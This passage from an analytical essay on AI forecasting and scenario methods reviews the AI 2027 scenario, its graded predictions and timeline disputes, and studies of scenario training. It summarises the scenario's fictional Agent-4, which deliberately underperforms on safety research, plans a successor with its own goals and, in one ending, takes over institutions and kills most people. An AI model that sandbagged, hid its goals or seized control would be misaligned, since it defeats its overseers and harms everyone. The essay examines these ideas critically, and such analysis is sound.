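Advocates of robust decision making have a better answer. They use probabilities at the end of the analysis instead of the beginning, to calculate how likely a future would have to be to change the decision. If the first three futures in the example are equally likely, strict licensing has a higher expected score than the adaptive policy only when the chance of a disaster without warning is above about 17%. People who disagree about whether that chance is 1% or 10% can still agree on the adaptive policy.

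This works less well when the disaster is extinction. If failure in the fourth future scores −1,000 instead of 0, the threshold falls from 17% to about 0.17%, or 1 in 600. The decision then depends on a very small probability, and the 2022 tournament's experiment with the public showed how easily people's estimates of such probabilities shift. It also depends on how bad people think extinction would be, which forecasts can't determine.

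Changing the policy may be easier than estimating the probability. For example, inspectors could test models for dangerous abilities before release, so that the policy depends less on a visible accident. Analysts could then check the new version against the same futures to see whether it still fails, and whether the tests cost more than they are worth when AI progresses slowly.

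## The AI 2027 scenario and its dated predictions

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit staffed mainly by forecasters, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month account of how companies could automate AI research and, by the end of 2027, build superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Unlike the Centre for Future Generations, which published a set of futures and declined to say which was likely, the project tried to get one detailed story right. Because the story is full of dates and numbers, anyone can now check its first twenty months.

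### Writing the story

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. In it he correctly predicted AI systems that reason in written steps, sweeping American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. OpenAI hired him a year later, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and he left in 2024. He wrote AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the leaderboard of a RAND forecasting programme, and the researchers Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

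The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 onwards, they also had to estimate how much AI would speed up its own improvement. They estimated how long each step would take people alone, then shortened that time to account for AI's help. For example, a step that would take people four years would take about five months if AI made research ten times as fast. They thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the scenario.

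AI 2027 drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which 8 to 14 people spend four hours acting out the development of AGI. Play begins in April 2027 because the authors consider that the last point in the story that is anywhere near a robust prediction. The AI Futures Project has run the exercise more than 30 times. Most games end with superintelligence, and all include cyberattacks. China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated to a world war.

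The story was only partly based on the team's forecasts. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview (Filan, 2026), Lifland said that the team had copied its estimates of computing power into the story but had finished its forecasts of dates later, mainly to explain its reasoning. Moving events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the dates stayed the same even though Kokotajlo's own median had moved later by the time of publication. A long story is harder to revise than a probability, so its dates can fall behind the forecasts.

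### One story with two endings

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that is slightly ahead of its rivals. In 2025 its AI agents are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026 they make the company's progress on algorithms 50% faster, and in mid-2026 the Chinese government begins to merge the country's AI research. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) of OpenBrain's best model, and progress then speeds up.

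| What OpenBrain's AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|
| The best human coder's work on AI research, faster and cheaply | March 2027 |
| All the cognitive work of the best AI researchers, faster and cheaply | August 2027 |
| AI research vastly better than any human's | November 2027 |
| Every cognitive task much better than the best humans | December 2027 |

By September, 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 are working at about 50 times human speed. The copies hold back on safety research that might expose them, and they plan to build a successor that shares their goals. OpenBrain's researchers have no proof of this, but they notice that Agent-4 does better on some safety tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been trying to do them badly. A whistleblower tells the press, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4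 while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

In the "race" ending, which the team considers more likely, the committee carries on. AI systems gradually take over the running of companies, governments and factories, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer design and people keep control. Lifland told Filan that the team had tried to write a hopeful ending in which people had plenty of time to make AI safe, but could not make the international politics realistic. Diplomats might have found a realistic path that four AI researchers missed.

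AI 2027's two endings share the same events until autumn 2027, so it has only one version of the next few years. A scenario set offers several. In one storyline of Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, investors lose interest and private funding for huge training facilities dries up. Nothing like that happens in AI 2027. The scenario set keeps readers aware that AI progress could slow, while the single timeline in AI 2027 shows them what its authors expect, which they can later check against events.

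The endings are also extreme. AI Futures Project's *Our first project* describes them as an AI takeover and a utopia "(sort of)". In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a survey of ways to study the future of AI, Avin (2024) warns against focusing on utopias and dystopias and recommends mapping the large space between them.

### Ten likely steps

If a story has ten steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that everything happens as told is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). If each step is 90% likely, the chance is about 35%. Every added detail makes the story less likely, yet many readers find a detailed story more believable than a bare claim that people could lose control of AI. Experiments have also found that imagining a scenario can raise people's estimates of its probability. Lifland told Filan that the danger feels more real in a story than in an abstract argument. That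 helps to get people's attention, but it is a poor way to help them estimate the risk.

Readers can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing the danger because one detail is implausible. AI 2027 gives Agent-4 specific goals, and Lifland recalls putting the chance of those goals at perhaps 10% or 20%. But an AI with different goals might also resist human control. If the ending depends on only three of the ten steps, its chance is about 51% (0.8³). The probability of one story is a minimum for the probability of its ending, because other stories can end the same way. An analyst can change each detail in turn and see whether the ending still follows.

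Choosing the most likely event at every point does not produce a realistic story either. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52% (1 − 0.97²⁴). He thinks AI 2027 probably contains too few such surprises.

The authors defend their level of detail by arguing that vague claims are hard to check. Writing everything out made them notice questions they had missed, and it gives critics something definite to dispute. They offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing their minds about an important forecast and $2,500 for a good rival scenario. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Even God Can’t Skip the Bureaucrats* (2025) made the related point that such a concrete report is easy to test afterwards but harder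 to get right. The defence is a good one, since people did find errors and the authors corrected several, but it works best for the parts of the story that someone can measure.

### Predictions up to late 2026

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions in February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which calculates a "pace" for each measure. If the scenario reaches a milestone after 12 months and the real world takes 16, the pace is 75%. The table combines their results with later ones from the AI Futures Project, from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and from Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*.

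| In the story | Date in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults | Mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October 2025 |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year | Late 2025 | OpenAI earned about $20 billion |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | Late 2025 | The lead was 0–2 months |
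| China begins to merge its AI research | Mid-2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete |
| The best Chinese models are six months behind | Mid-2026 | They were about seven months behind |
| The leading company earns $38 billion a year | September 2026 | Anthropic earned about $65 billion |

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and a fuller update that summer gave 70–90%. These figures depend on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 measures in the first grading concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category to keep it from dominating. The mean of the individual predictions would have been 75%, and the median 84%.

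They use this pace to adjust the scenario's later dates. In the story, AI automates coding at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, that would take about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65). This delays automated coding to late 2027 and superintelligence from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. The calculation assumes that every part of the story slows by the same proportion. But the events of 2027 depend on AI speeding up its own development, and accurate predictions for 2025 and 2026 are little evidence of how strong that effect will be.

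AI companies also seem to have made this progress with less computing power than *AI 2027* predicted. In the scenario, OpenBrain's best public model in late 2025 takes 10²⁷ operations to train. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that any real company had used much more computing power to train a model than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, though they were very unsure. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If better algorithms explain the difference, a rule that covers only very large training runs would miss some of the most capable models.

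AI 2027 was least accurate about politics. The AI Futures Project concedes that the section "China Wakes Up" looks like a miss, and calls its forecast of public concern about AI its biggest error, though it suspects that it chose a poor measure. Nardo finds the same pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, where Kokotajlo was mostly right about technology but wrongly expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. Forecasters can extrapolate trends in computing power but have no comparable trend for a government's decisions. This is a serious weakness in AI 2027, whose two endings depend on a committee's vote.

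Still, Todd scored several groups' forecasts of 18 months of AI progress and ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate, even though events have moved more slowly than in the scenario. As in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters underestimated progress more than AI experts did.

As with the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy is weak evidence about the danger, because people who expect the slowdown ending and people who expect the race ending would have made the same predictions for 2025 and 2026.

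### Criticism of the timeline model

The main technical dispute is about the curve behind the 2027 date. METR had found that the length of coding tasks AI could complete doubled every 7 months from 2019 to 2024 and every 4 months after that. AI 2027 gave considerable weight to the possibility that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before.

In June 2025 a critic who writes as "titotal" published an analysis of the model and objected to its assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, infinitely many doublings take only 40 months in total, because 4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 40. AI could then complete tasks of any length by about August 2028. The date would be the same even if AI could manage only one-second tasks today, so the measurements of present ability, which made the forecast look empirical, hardly affect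 it.

The forecasters replied that some acceleration is reasonable, because an AI that can do everything people can do would have no maximum task length. This is a fair argument for acceleration at some point, but it doesn't show that the acceleration has begun or that 10% is the right figure. In July 2025 they corrected parts of the forecast, which made its median a year and a half later, and said that 2027 remained a serious possibility. They later found that the model had not produced the curve on their original graph. At the end of 2025, AI was progressing at 1.04 times the pace of a correct curve and 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken one.

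Measurements since then support the critic's view. On the correct curve, AI at the end of 2026 would complete tasks that take a person about three working weeks, or 120 hours, with 80% reliability. METR measured 3.1 hours in May, so that figure would have to double more than five times in under eight months. At METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, it would double about twice and reach roughly 14 hours. METR has changed its tasks, and companies have stronger unreleased models, but those models would have to be nearly a year ahead to close the gap.

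The project's forecasters also disagreed with each other. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. The scenario could follow only one schedule, and it used the faster forecasters' schedule. Readers saw "2027" in the title, and The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) quoted Kokotajlo predicting AI "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

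Another objection is to the plot. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* argues that making a race with a Chinese company the main conflict conveys that it matters greatly who builds superintelligence first. The AI 2027 authors say the story is not a recommendation and that slowing down is the better choice. But readers can absorb the idea of a race without noticing it, much as participants in causal layered analysis find that a metaphor has limited their options. The merger of Chinese AI research, which helps drive the race in the story, has not happened.

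### Revised dates

The authors pushed their forecasts back during 2025 and brought them forward during 2026. They now mostly forecast the date of the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling faster than they had thought. Another was that a new Anthropic model impressed Kokotajlo, who lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. If task length doubles every four months, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

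In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. In the simplest version of the second method, the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates are that AI doubles programmers' speed today, that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The speed-up minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

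The result depends heavily on the starting speed-up. METR found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times in one study, although it thought its method had biased the result downwards. Anthropic employees reported an average of 4 times in a survey. The same calculation gives about 44 months starting from 1.04 and about 13 starting from 4. The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their views.

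The AI 2027 forecasters also admitted that they had not been clear about what they were forecasting. Some had tried to predict when AI would reach each milestone, while others had assumed that no government would slow it down. All their forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible. That makes the dates easier to compare, but a reader who wants to know what will happen must also estimate how governments will respond.

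### Hopeful scenarios and repeated games

The Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, also combined stories with forecasts in its AI Pathways project, which published two hopeful scenarios for 2035. In one, people build powerful AI tools that they can control instead of autonomous AGI. In the other, they favour decentralised and defensive technologies. The project attached Metaculus questions to the scenarios so that outside forecasters could estimate whether events were heading that way. AI 2027, by contrast, was written and graded by the same people.

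These questions are useful only if the answers would differ between the scenario and its rivals. Suppose an analyst gives a hopeful scenario a 10% chance, and a treaty has a 60% chance of passing by 2028 if the world is on that path and a 20% chance if it is not. If the treaty passes, the odds on the scenario triple from 1:9 to 3:9, so its probability rises to 25%. If the treaty fails, the probability falls to about 5%.

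Playing through many scenarios is another way to avoid relying on a single story. Avin concluded that no available method reliably predicts the future of AI, but that role-play and similar exercises can widen the range of futures people consider and give them a common language for discussing those futures. He criticized fiction because its authors need to entertain and are rarely held accountable for misleading readers. AI 2027 had a writer whose job was to make it engaging, though its authors have accepted more responsibility for their mistakes than most novelists do.

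Avin's survey led to Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Avin and two colleagues, draws on 43 games that they and other facilitators ran over four years. Races between players repeatedly made the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity and unexpected crises could also change the course of a game. AI 2027 reflects one group's decisions about what each government would do, while different players made those decisions in each game of Intelligence Rising, so a recurring pattern was less likely to reflect one person's imagination.

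The races could still reflect the game's rules. If the designers make AI advance quickly and reward the leader, races will follow no matter who plays. Facilitators also remember striking games better than dull ones. The 43 games are too few to rule out rare outcomes. An outcome that never occurred in them could still have about a 7% chance per game (3 ÷ 43, a standard approximation), which is very high for an extinction risk.

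The AI Futures Project could learn more from its own exercises by recording them in the same way. It publicly describes "most" games as ending in superintelligence and "a few" as leading to world war, without giving numbers. If it published how often players slowed down, signed a treaty or lost control, readers could see how unusual the published story is among the games that informed it. The organisers could also change one rule in half of the games, such as how far ahead the leading company starts, and compare the results.

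## Experiments on scenario exercises and forecasting accuracy

A scenario like AI 2027 could improve people's forecasts by drawing their attention to possibilities they had ignored. It could also make their forecasts worse, because a vivid story tends to seem more likely than it is. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the organisers of the 2022 existential risk tournament, has found evidence of both effects. Scenario training made volunteers' forecasts more accurate in one of his team's experiments, but imagining scenarios made experts' forecasts less accurate in another.

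### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

The closest thing to a direct trial ran from September 2011 to April 2012, in the first year of the IARPA tournament. Mellers and colleagues, including Tetlock, competed as part of the Good Judgment Project, one of five university teams. They randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. In each group, some people forecast alone, some forecast alone but could see how others had answered, and some worked in teams of up to 25.

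Each kind of training took about 45 minutes. The scenario module taught people to imagine new futures, take more possibilities seriously and draw decision trees. The probability module taught them to use reference classes and averaging, extend existing trends and guard against overconfidence.

The project scored 85 questions that year. Forecasters with scenario training were more accurate than those with no training (t = 3.25), and forecasters with probability training were more accurate than those with scenario training (t = 2.23, p = 0.026). With about 1,050 people in each comparison, the differences are roughly 0.2 and 0.14 standard deviations (2t ÷ √1,050). These gains are small, but the training took each person less than an hour.

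The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better, at three points in the life of a question. Each figure is the mean for people working alone, people who could see others' answers and people in teams.

| When people made the forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
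| Last week | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Scenario training helped mainly in the first week, when people knew least, while the advantage of probability training lasted until the question closed. In the last week, teams with scenario training did slightly worse than untrained teams (0.24 against 0.22). This pattern is encouraging for people who use scenarios on long-term problems, where there is little evidence yet. But it may partly reflect which questions forecasters chose to answer, because these averages, unlike the main comparison between the groups, don't correct for that.

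The evidence that both kinds of training help is stronger than the evidence for ranking one above the other. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed the first year's data using only people who worked alone and answered more than 30 questions. Scenario training improved their scores by 11% and probability training by 10%, which was not a significant difference. But each trained group had fewer than 120 people, so the analysis had less than a one in five chance of detecting a gap of 0.14 standard deviations. Nobody collected better evidence later, because the project merged the two modules in its second year.

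It is also unclear which part of the scenario module helped. Besides imagining futures, forecasters learned that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 100%, that people tend to predict too much change, and that they should give a range they are 95% sure contains the outcome. These rules alone might have improved their forecasts just as much.

Some later evidence suggests that the rules accounted for much of the training's benefit. In the tournament's fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used in each explanation. Chang and colleagues found that explanations based on comparison classes were associated with better scores, while those using the training's political principles, which included watching for "wildcard" scenarios, were not. The forecasters chose their own labels, so this is only a correlation.

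Good average accuracy can hide poor results on rare events. One question from the first year was whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged a Brier score of 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. These scores are equivalent to steady forecasts of about 15% and 19%, so the trained teams did worse because they were slightly more confident that no civilian would be killed. Their method may still have been sound, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. But people who worry about AI catastrophe care more about rare surprises than about the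 many questions on which nothing happens.

No question in the tournament stayed open for more than 418 days, and most closed far sooner. J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock acknowledge in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020) that even the best forecasters become hard to tell from random guessers three to five years ahead. Researchers can test longer forecasts only if someone recorded them decades ago. For *Long range subjective probability*, Tetlock and colleagues used forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that nobody could fully score until 2022. They chose national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons as topics because these change slowly and have known antecedents, unlike advanced AI.

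The trial also tested a short lesson rather than a scenario workshop like the Hungarian backcasting exercise, whose participants spent two days writing futures with colleagues. An earlier experiment by Tetlock came closer to such a workshop.

### Imagining the break-up of Canada

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is best known for showing that political experts forecast badly. When they were 100% certain of something, it happened only about 80% of the time. The "foxes", who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves more, did better than the "hedgehogs", who explained the world through one big theory. But Tetlock also describes an experiment in which the foxes' open-mindedness harmed them.

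Philip Tetlock asked experts to imagine many ways Canada might break up and many possible futures for Japan's economy, as scenario consultants ask their clients to do. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's account on Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to 158%. The exercise also raised their probabilities for events that never happened. The largest errors came from "foxes", experts who draw on many ideas rather than one big theory, when they specialised in the country they were judging.

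Tetlock's explanation is that people find a possibility more believable when they break it into parts. An expert starts with the vague idea that Canada might break up, then pictures Quebec leaving, the Maritime provinces clinging to Ontario, and Alberta moving closer to the United States. Each picture is plausible, and it becomes hard to keep in mind the duller possibility that nothing happens.

Rescaling an expert's probabilities to total 100% can leave much of the error in place, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an expert starts with a 75% chance that Canada stays together and a 25% chance that it breaks up. After imagining five ways it could break up, the expert gives each a probability of about 17%, or 83% in all, which brings the total to 158%. Dividing everything by 1.58 brings the total back to 100%, but the chance of a break-up is now 53% instead of 25%. If Canada stays together,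 the expert's Brier score worsens from 0.13 to 0.55, while answering 50% would have scored 0.5.

Probabilities that add up to 158% are wrong whatever happened to Canada. The finding that the experts became less accurate is weaker because it rests on two countries. Quebec's voters rejected independence by only about one percentage point in 1995, and if they had approved it, the foxes' imagined scenarios would have looked like good forecasts.

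People can also underestimate possibilities that nobody shows them. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people lists of reasons why a car might not start. When the lists left out several major causes, people raised the probability of "all other problems" by much less than they should have. So whether a scenario exercise improves an estimate depends on whether the estimate was too low or too high to begin with. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 might have done better if they had spent an hour imagining how it could happen. The same kind of exercise could push people who already think about AI disasters every day further from the truth.

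The hedgehogs resisted the exercise because they dismissed odd possibilities. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) found that experts with strong theories and a preference for settled explanations were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. The same habit would keep a person from giving possible futures probabilities that add up to 158%, but it would also keep them from noticing a real danger that their theory left out.

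The scenario module in the Good Judgment Project's trial may explain why its results appear to conflict with those of the Canadian experiment. The module warned forecasters about errors that the experts in the Canadian experiment made, including probabilities that add up to more than 100% and predictions of too much change. If this explanation is right, people can benefit from imagining more futures when they also check their numbers. It is a guess, because the two studies also differed in who took part and what they forecast.

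An AI risk analyst can guard against the problem by asking a panel for the total probability of an AI catastrophe before anyone discusses scenarios. After the discussion, the analyst should ask for the probability of a catastrophe caused mainly by each route, such as an engineered pathogen or the takeover of military systems. The question specifies the main cause because two routes could happen together, and their separate probabilities could then rightly add up to more than the total. If the figures still add up to more than the original total, the panel has to decide whether it learned something from the scenarios or whether they only made the danger more vivid.

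### Benefits other than accuracy

Many scenario planners would object that accuracy is the wrong test. They use scenarios to unsettle managers' assumptions, so that managers notice changes earlier and plan for more than one future. That aim is reasonable, and researchers can also test it by studying how participants think and decide.

Frith and Tapinos (2020) reviewed this evidence in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*. A realist synthesis is a literature review that asks how an intervention works and under what conditions. Frith and Tapinos found that scenario planning seems to need conditions such as adequate time, support from leaders, a group with varied backgrounds and a setting where people feel safe to disagree. It may then change people's minds through conversation, memorable stories, contrasting futures and the effort of stating their assumptions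 aloud.

Frith and Tapinos say that they studied how scenario planning works and did not test whether it works. Much of the literature they used is weak. They quote an earlier review by Hodgkinson and Healey, who wrote that the evidence "primarily comprises anecdotal case accounts authored by practitioners". Frith and Tapinos added three workshops that Frith had run in England's National Health Service, each designed around their theory. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with statements such as one saying that the contrasting scenarios had broadened their view of what was plausible. These ratings are likely to be biased upward, because participants had just spent a day with a friendly facilitator.

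The most useful observations from these workshops did not fit the usual advice. Scenario planners generally believe people learn more from writing their own scenarios, but one group that received ready-made scenarios from a consultancy did not feel it had missed anything. Participants in another workshop said they would have preferred to think forwards from the present instead of backwards from an imaginary future. Most of them worked in day-to-day operations and were not used to thinking far ahead. The same is probably true of many of the officials and engineers who will have to carry out AI policy, so this preference may matter for backcasting.

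Frith and Tapinos think scenarios work partly through the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed chain of events more likely than a simpler claim that includes it. Scoblic and Tetlock give the example of judging a war with China that begins in the Taiwan Strait more likely than a war with China from any cause. Forecasters regard this as a reason to distrust scenarios. Some scenario planners think it helps, because a manager who finds an unfamiliar future believable will stop being overconfident about the expected one. They are using one error to offset another, but the method doesn't ensure that the two are the same size.

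Experiments give some support to the claims that scenario exercises improve thinking. Frith and Tapinos report research by Meissner and Wulf in which postgraduate students who saw a problem from several points of view were less prone to framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, officials might approve a safety test that "catches 90% of dangerous models" and reject one that "misses 10%". The students' bias fell only if they worked through the whole scenario process. This benefit matters for AI policy, where companies and campaigners describe the same evidence in different ways. But the participants were students, and the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts or whether it holds when people's jobs depend on the decision.

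The evidence on overconfidence is mixed. The business scholar Paul Schoemaker found that MBA students who built scenarios widened the ranges they gave for uncertain quantities. Kuhn and Sniezek found that conflicting scenarios made people feel more uncertain but did not make them less confident in their judgements.

Researchers can use a scoring rule to test whether widening a range improves a forecast. For a range that a person is 90% sure contains the true value, a standard score is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it, and lower is better. Suppose someone predicts that a training run will cost between 10 and 20 million dollars, then widens this to between 8 and 24 million after a scenario workshop. If the true cost is 22 million, the score improves from 50 (10 + 20 × 2) to 16. If it is 15 million, the score worsens from 10 to 16. Over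 many questions, the workshop helps only if people's original ranges were too narrow. Schoemaker found that scenarios change people's ranges, but showing that the change is an improvement requires scoring the ranges against actual outcomes.

Evidence is thinnest on whether better thinking eventually leads to better results. Rohrbeck and Kum's seven-year study found that firms with advanced foresight practices later did much better than average. It measured the practices before the results, which makes it less likely that the profits led the firms to take up foresight. But well-run firms may be more likely both to invest in foresight and to do well, so a fairer study would compare each firm's growth with its own growth before it invested in foresight. Frith and Tapinos found few long follow-ups of scenario projects, and they cite research on strategy workshops in general that found limited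 benefits from single events. They also describe a scenario project that failed because of the chief executive's behaviour towards her managers. Researchers who study only organisations that finish the process and stay with it will miss such cases.

Governments that want to use foresight as evidence face the same gap. ANZSOG's *Using strategic foresight as evidence in policymaking* (2026), a summary of an article by De Vito and Taffoni for public servants in Australia and New Zealand, reports that the field has no agreed quality standards. De Vito and Taffoni propose that foresight should be robust, suit the setting, and include people whose views might otherwise be missing. Robust means that people can see and contest the methods and that the findings don't depend on a single model. These are sensible conditions for a fair process and would help with deciding which outcomes to aim for, but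 none of them requires anyone to check later whether the exercise improved a decision.

### Forecasting questions attached to scenarios

In a 2020 article, Scoblic and Tetlock argue that scenarios cover too many futures for a policymaker to know which to prepare for, while a good forecast covers too little of the future to guide strategy. They propose attaching clusters of short-range forecasting questions to each scenario, so that the answers show which future is becoming more likely.

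RAND's attempt to calculate the best strategy for a nuclear war after the Second World War is a good example of why numbers alone are not enough. The analysts' model left out so many important variables that the resulting strategy called for a fleet of ageing bombers that carried no bombs, because the United States had too little nuclear material to arm them. The aircraft would have overwhelmed Soviet air defences, but the model ignored the pilots' lives. Herman Kahn developed his scenarios partly out of frustration with work like this.

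Scoblic and Tetlock's main example of the opposite problem is a 2020 RAND report with four scenarios for China in 2050, from "Triumphant China" to "Imploding China". They suggest three questions whose answers would point to a triumphant China. One was whether China would control Itu Aba, a Taiwan-held island in the South China Sea, on 31 December 2020. Another was whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. The third was when its global television network would have a larger weekly audience in Africa than Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster.

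Every question has to pass the clairvoyance test: someone who could see the future would be able to answer it without asking what it meant. "Will I fall in love?" fails, while "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes. A useful cluster of questions also covers different subjects, so that no single event can mislead the analyst. Forecasters keep updating their probabilities, which gives officials a warning before anything has happened. The US Navy, for example, would want to know if the chance of losing Itu Aba had risen from 10% to 20%.

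Enough time has passed to see how these questions would have worked. Taiwan still held the island at the end of 2020, and China's economy grew by about 5% in 2023. An analyst learns almost nothing from the growth result, because growth above 10% was very unlikely on any path. If the chance was 3% on the path to a triumphant China and 0.5% otherwise, a "no" would lower the probability of that scenario only from 25% to about 24.5%. The television question has a different flaw. The US government took most of Voice of America off the air in March 2025, so the Chinese network could overtake it without gaining any viewers. All three questions pass the clairvoyance test, but analysts still have to judge separately what the answers mean.

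The weak point of Scoblic and Tetlock's question clusters is that someone still has to decide which events are signs of which future, and accurate forecasts of those events cannot correct a bad choice. Scoblic and Tetlock criticise an older practice in which American intelligence analysts watched for listed signs of an attack, such as large troop movements. They cite a study of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s, which found that diplomats were often bad at telling which events of their own time would matter to history. This is good evidence against relying on signs that one analyst happens to notice, but it is also evidence against question clusters, which depend on the same kind of judgement.

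*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of Metaculus, turns the proposal into a procedure. A group first agrees on the topic and the decision it has to make, then writes scenarios. Next it breaks each scenario into the forces behind it and the signals that would show them at work, and rewrites the signals as questions that forecasters can answer. The group feeds the forecasts back into the scenarios and reconsiders them when an answer contradicts an important assumption. Finally, it briefs policymakers and starts again. One example in the paper breaks down the question of how AI will change now that AI agents are available as desktop products.

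Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman choose questions by their value of information, which is how much an answer is likely to improve a decision. This deals with part of the problem in the China example. Suppose that preparing for a scenario means losing 10 points but prevents a loss of 60 if the scenario happens. Preparing is then worthwhile only if the probability is above 1 in 6, so an analyst who puts it at 10% will not prepare. Now suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening if the scenario is going to happen and a 10% chance if it is not. If the event happens, the scenario's probability rises to about 36% and the analyst should prepare. Asking about this event is worth 1.6 points on average (0.05 × 60 − 0.14 × 10). If the chances were 15% and 10%, the event would raise the probability only to about 14%. The analyst would still not prepare, so the question would be worth nothing for this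 decision.

The calculation requires a probability for each event under each scenario, which is harder to judge than the probability of the event itself. It also assumes that the analyst could still prepare in time after seeing the sign. Both are serious difficulties for AI, where progress is fast and nobody has watched a scenario like this unfold.

The idea of combining scenarios with forecasting questions has spread faster than the evidence for it. RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* encourages US intelligence analysts to fit forecasting into their existing scenario planning, and the AI Pathways project attached Metaculus questions to its hopeful scenarios. Agachi and her co-authors call their method exploratory. No published trial appears to have compared officials given both scenarios and question clusters with officials given only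 one of them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's exercise on AI risk is a discouraging precedent for question clusters. Its 22 participants, who disagreed sharply, looked for the kind of question a cluster needs, but even the best one they found would barely have narrowed their disagreement. Clusters should work better for the speed of AI progress, because forecasters who expected different futures gave different answers about the next three years.

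## Why futures scholars and AI forecasters rarely work together

Having both futurists and forecasters helps when attaching forecasting questions to scenarios, but the two groups seldom work on the same projects. People on both sides have suggested reasons, such as that the groups ask different questions or distrust each other's evidence. Each reason implies something about when we would expect the groups to cooperate, which we can compare with what they have done.

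### How separate they are

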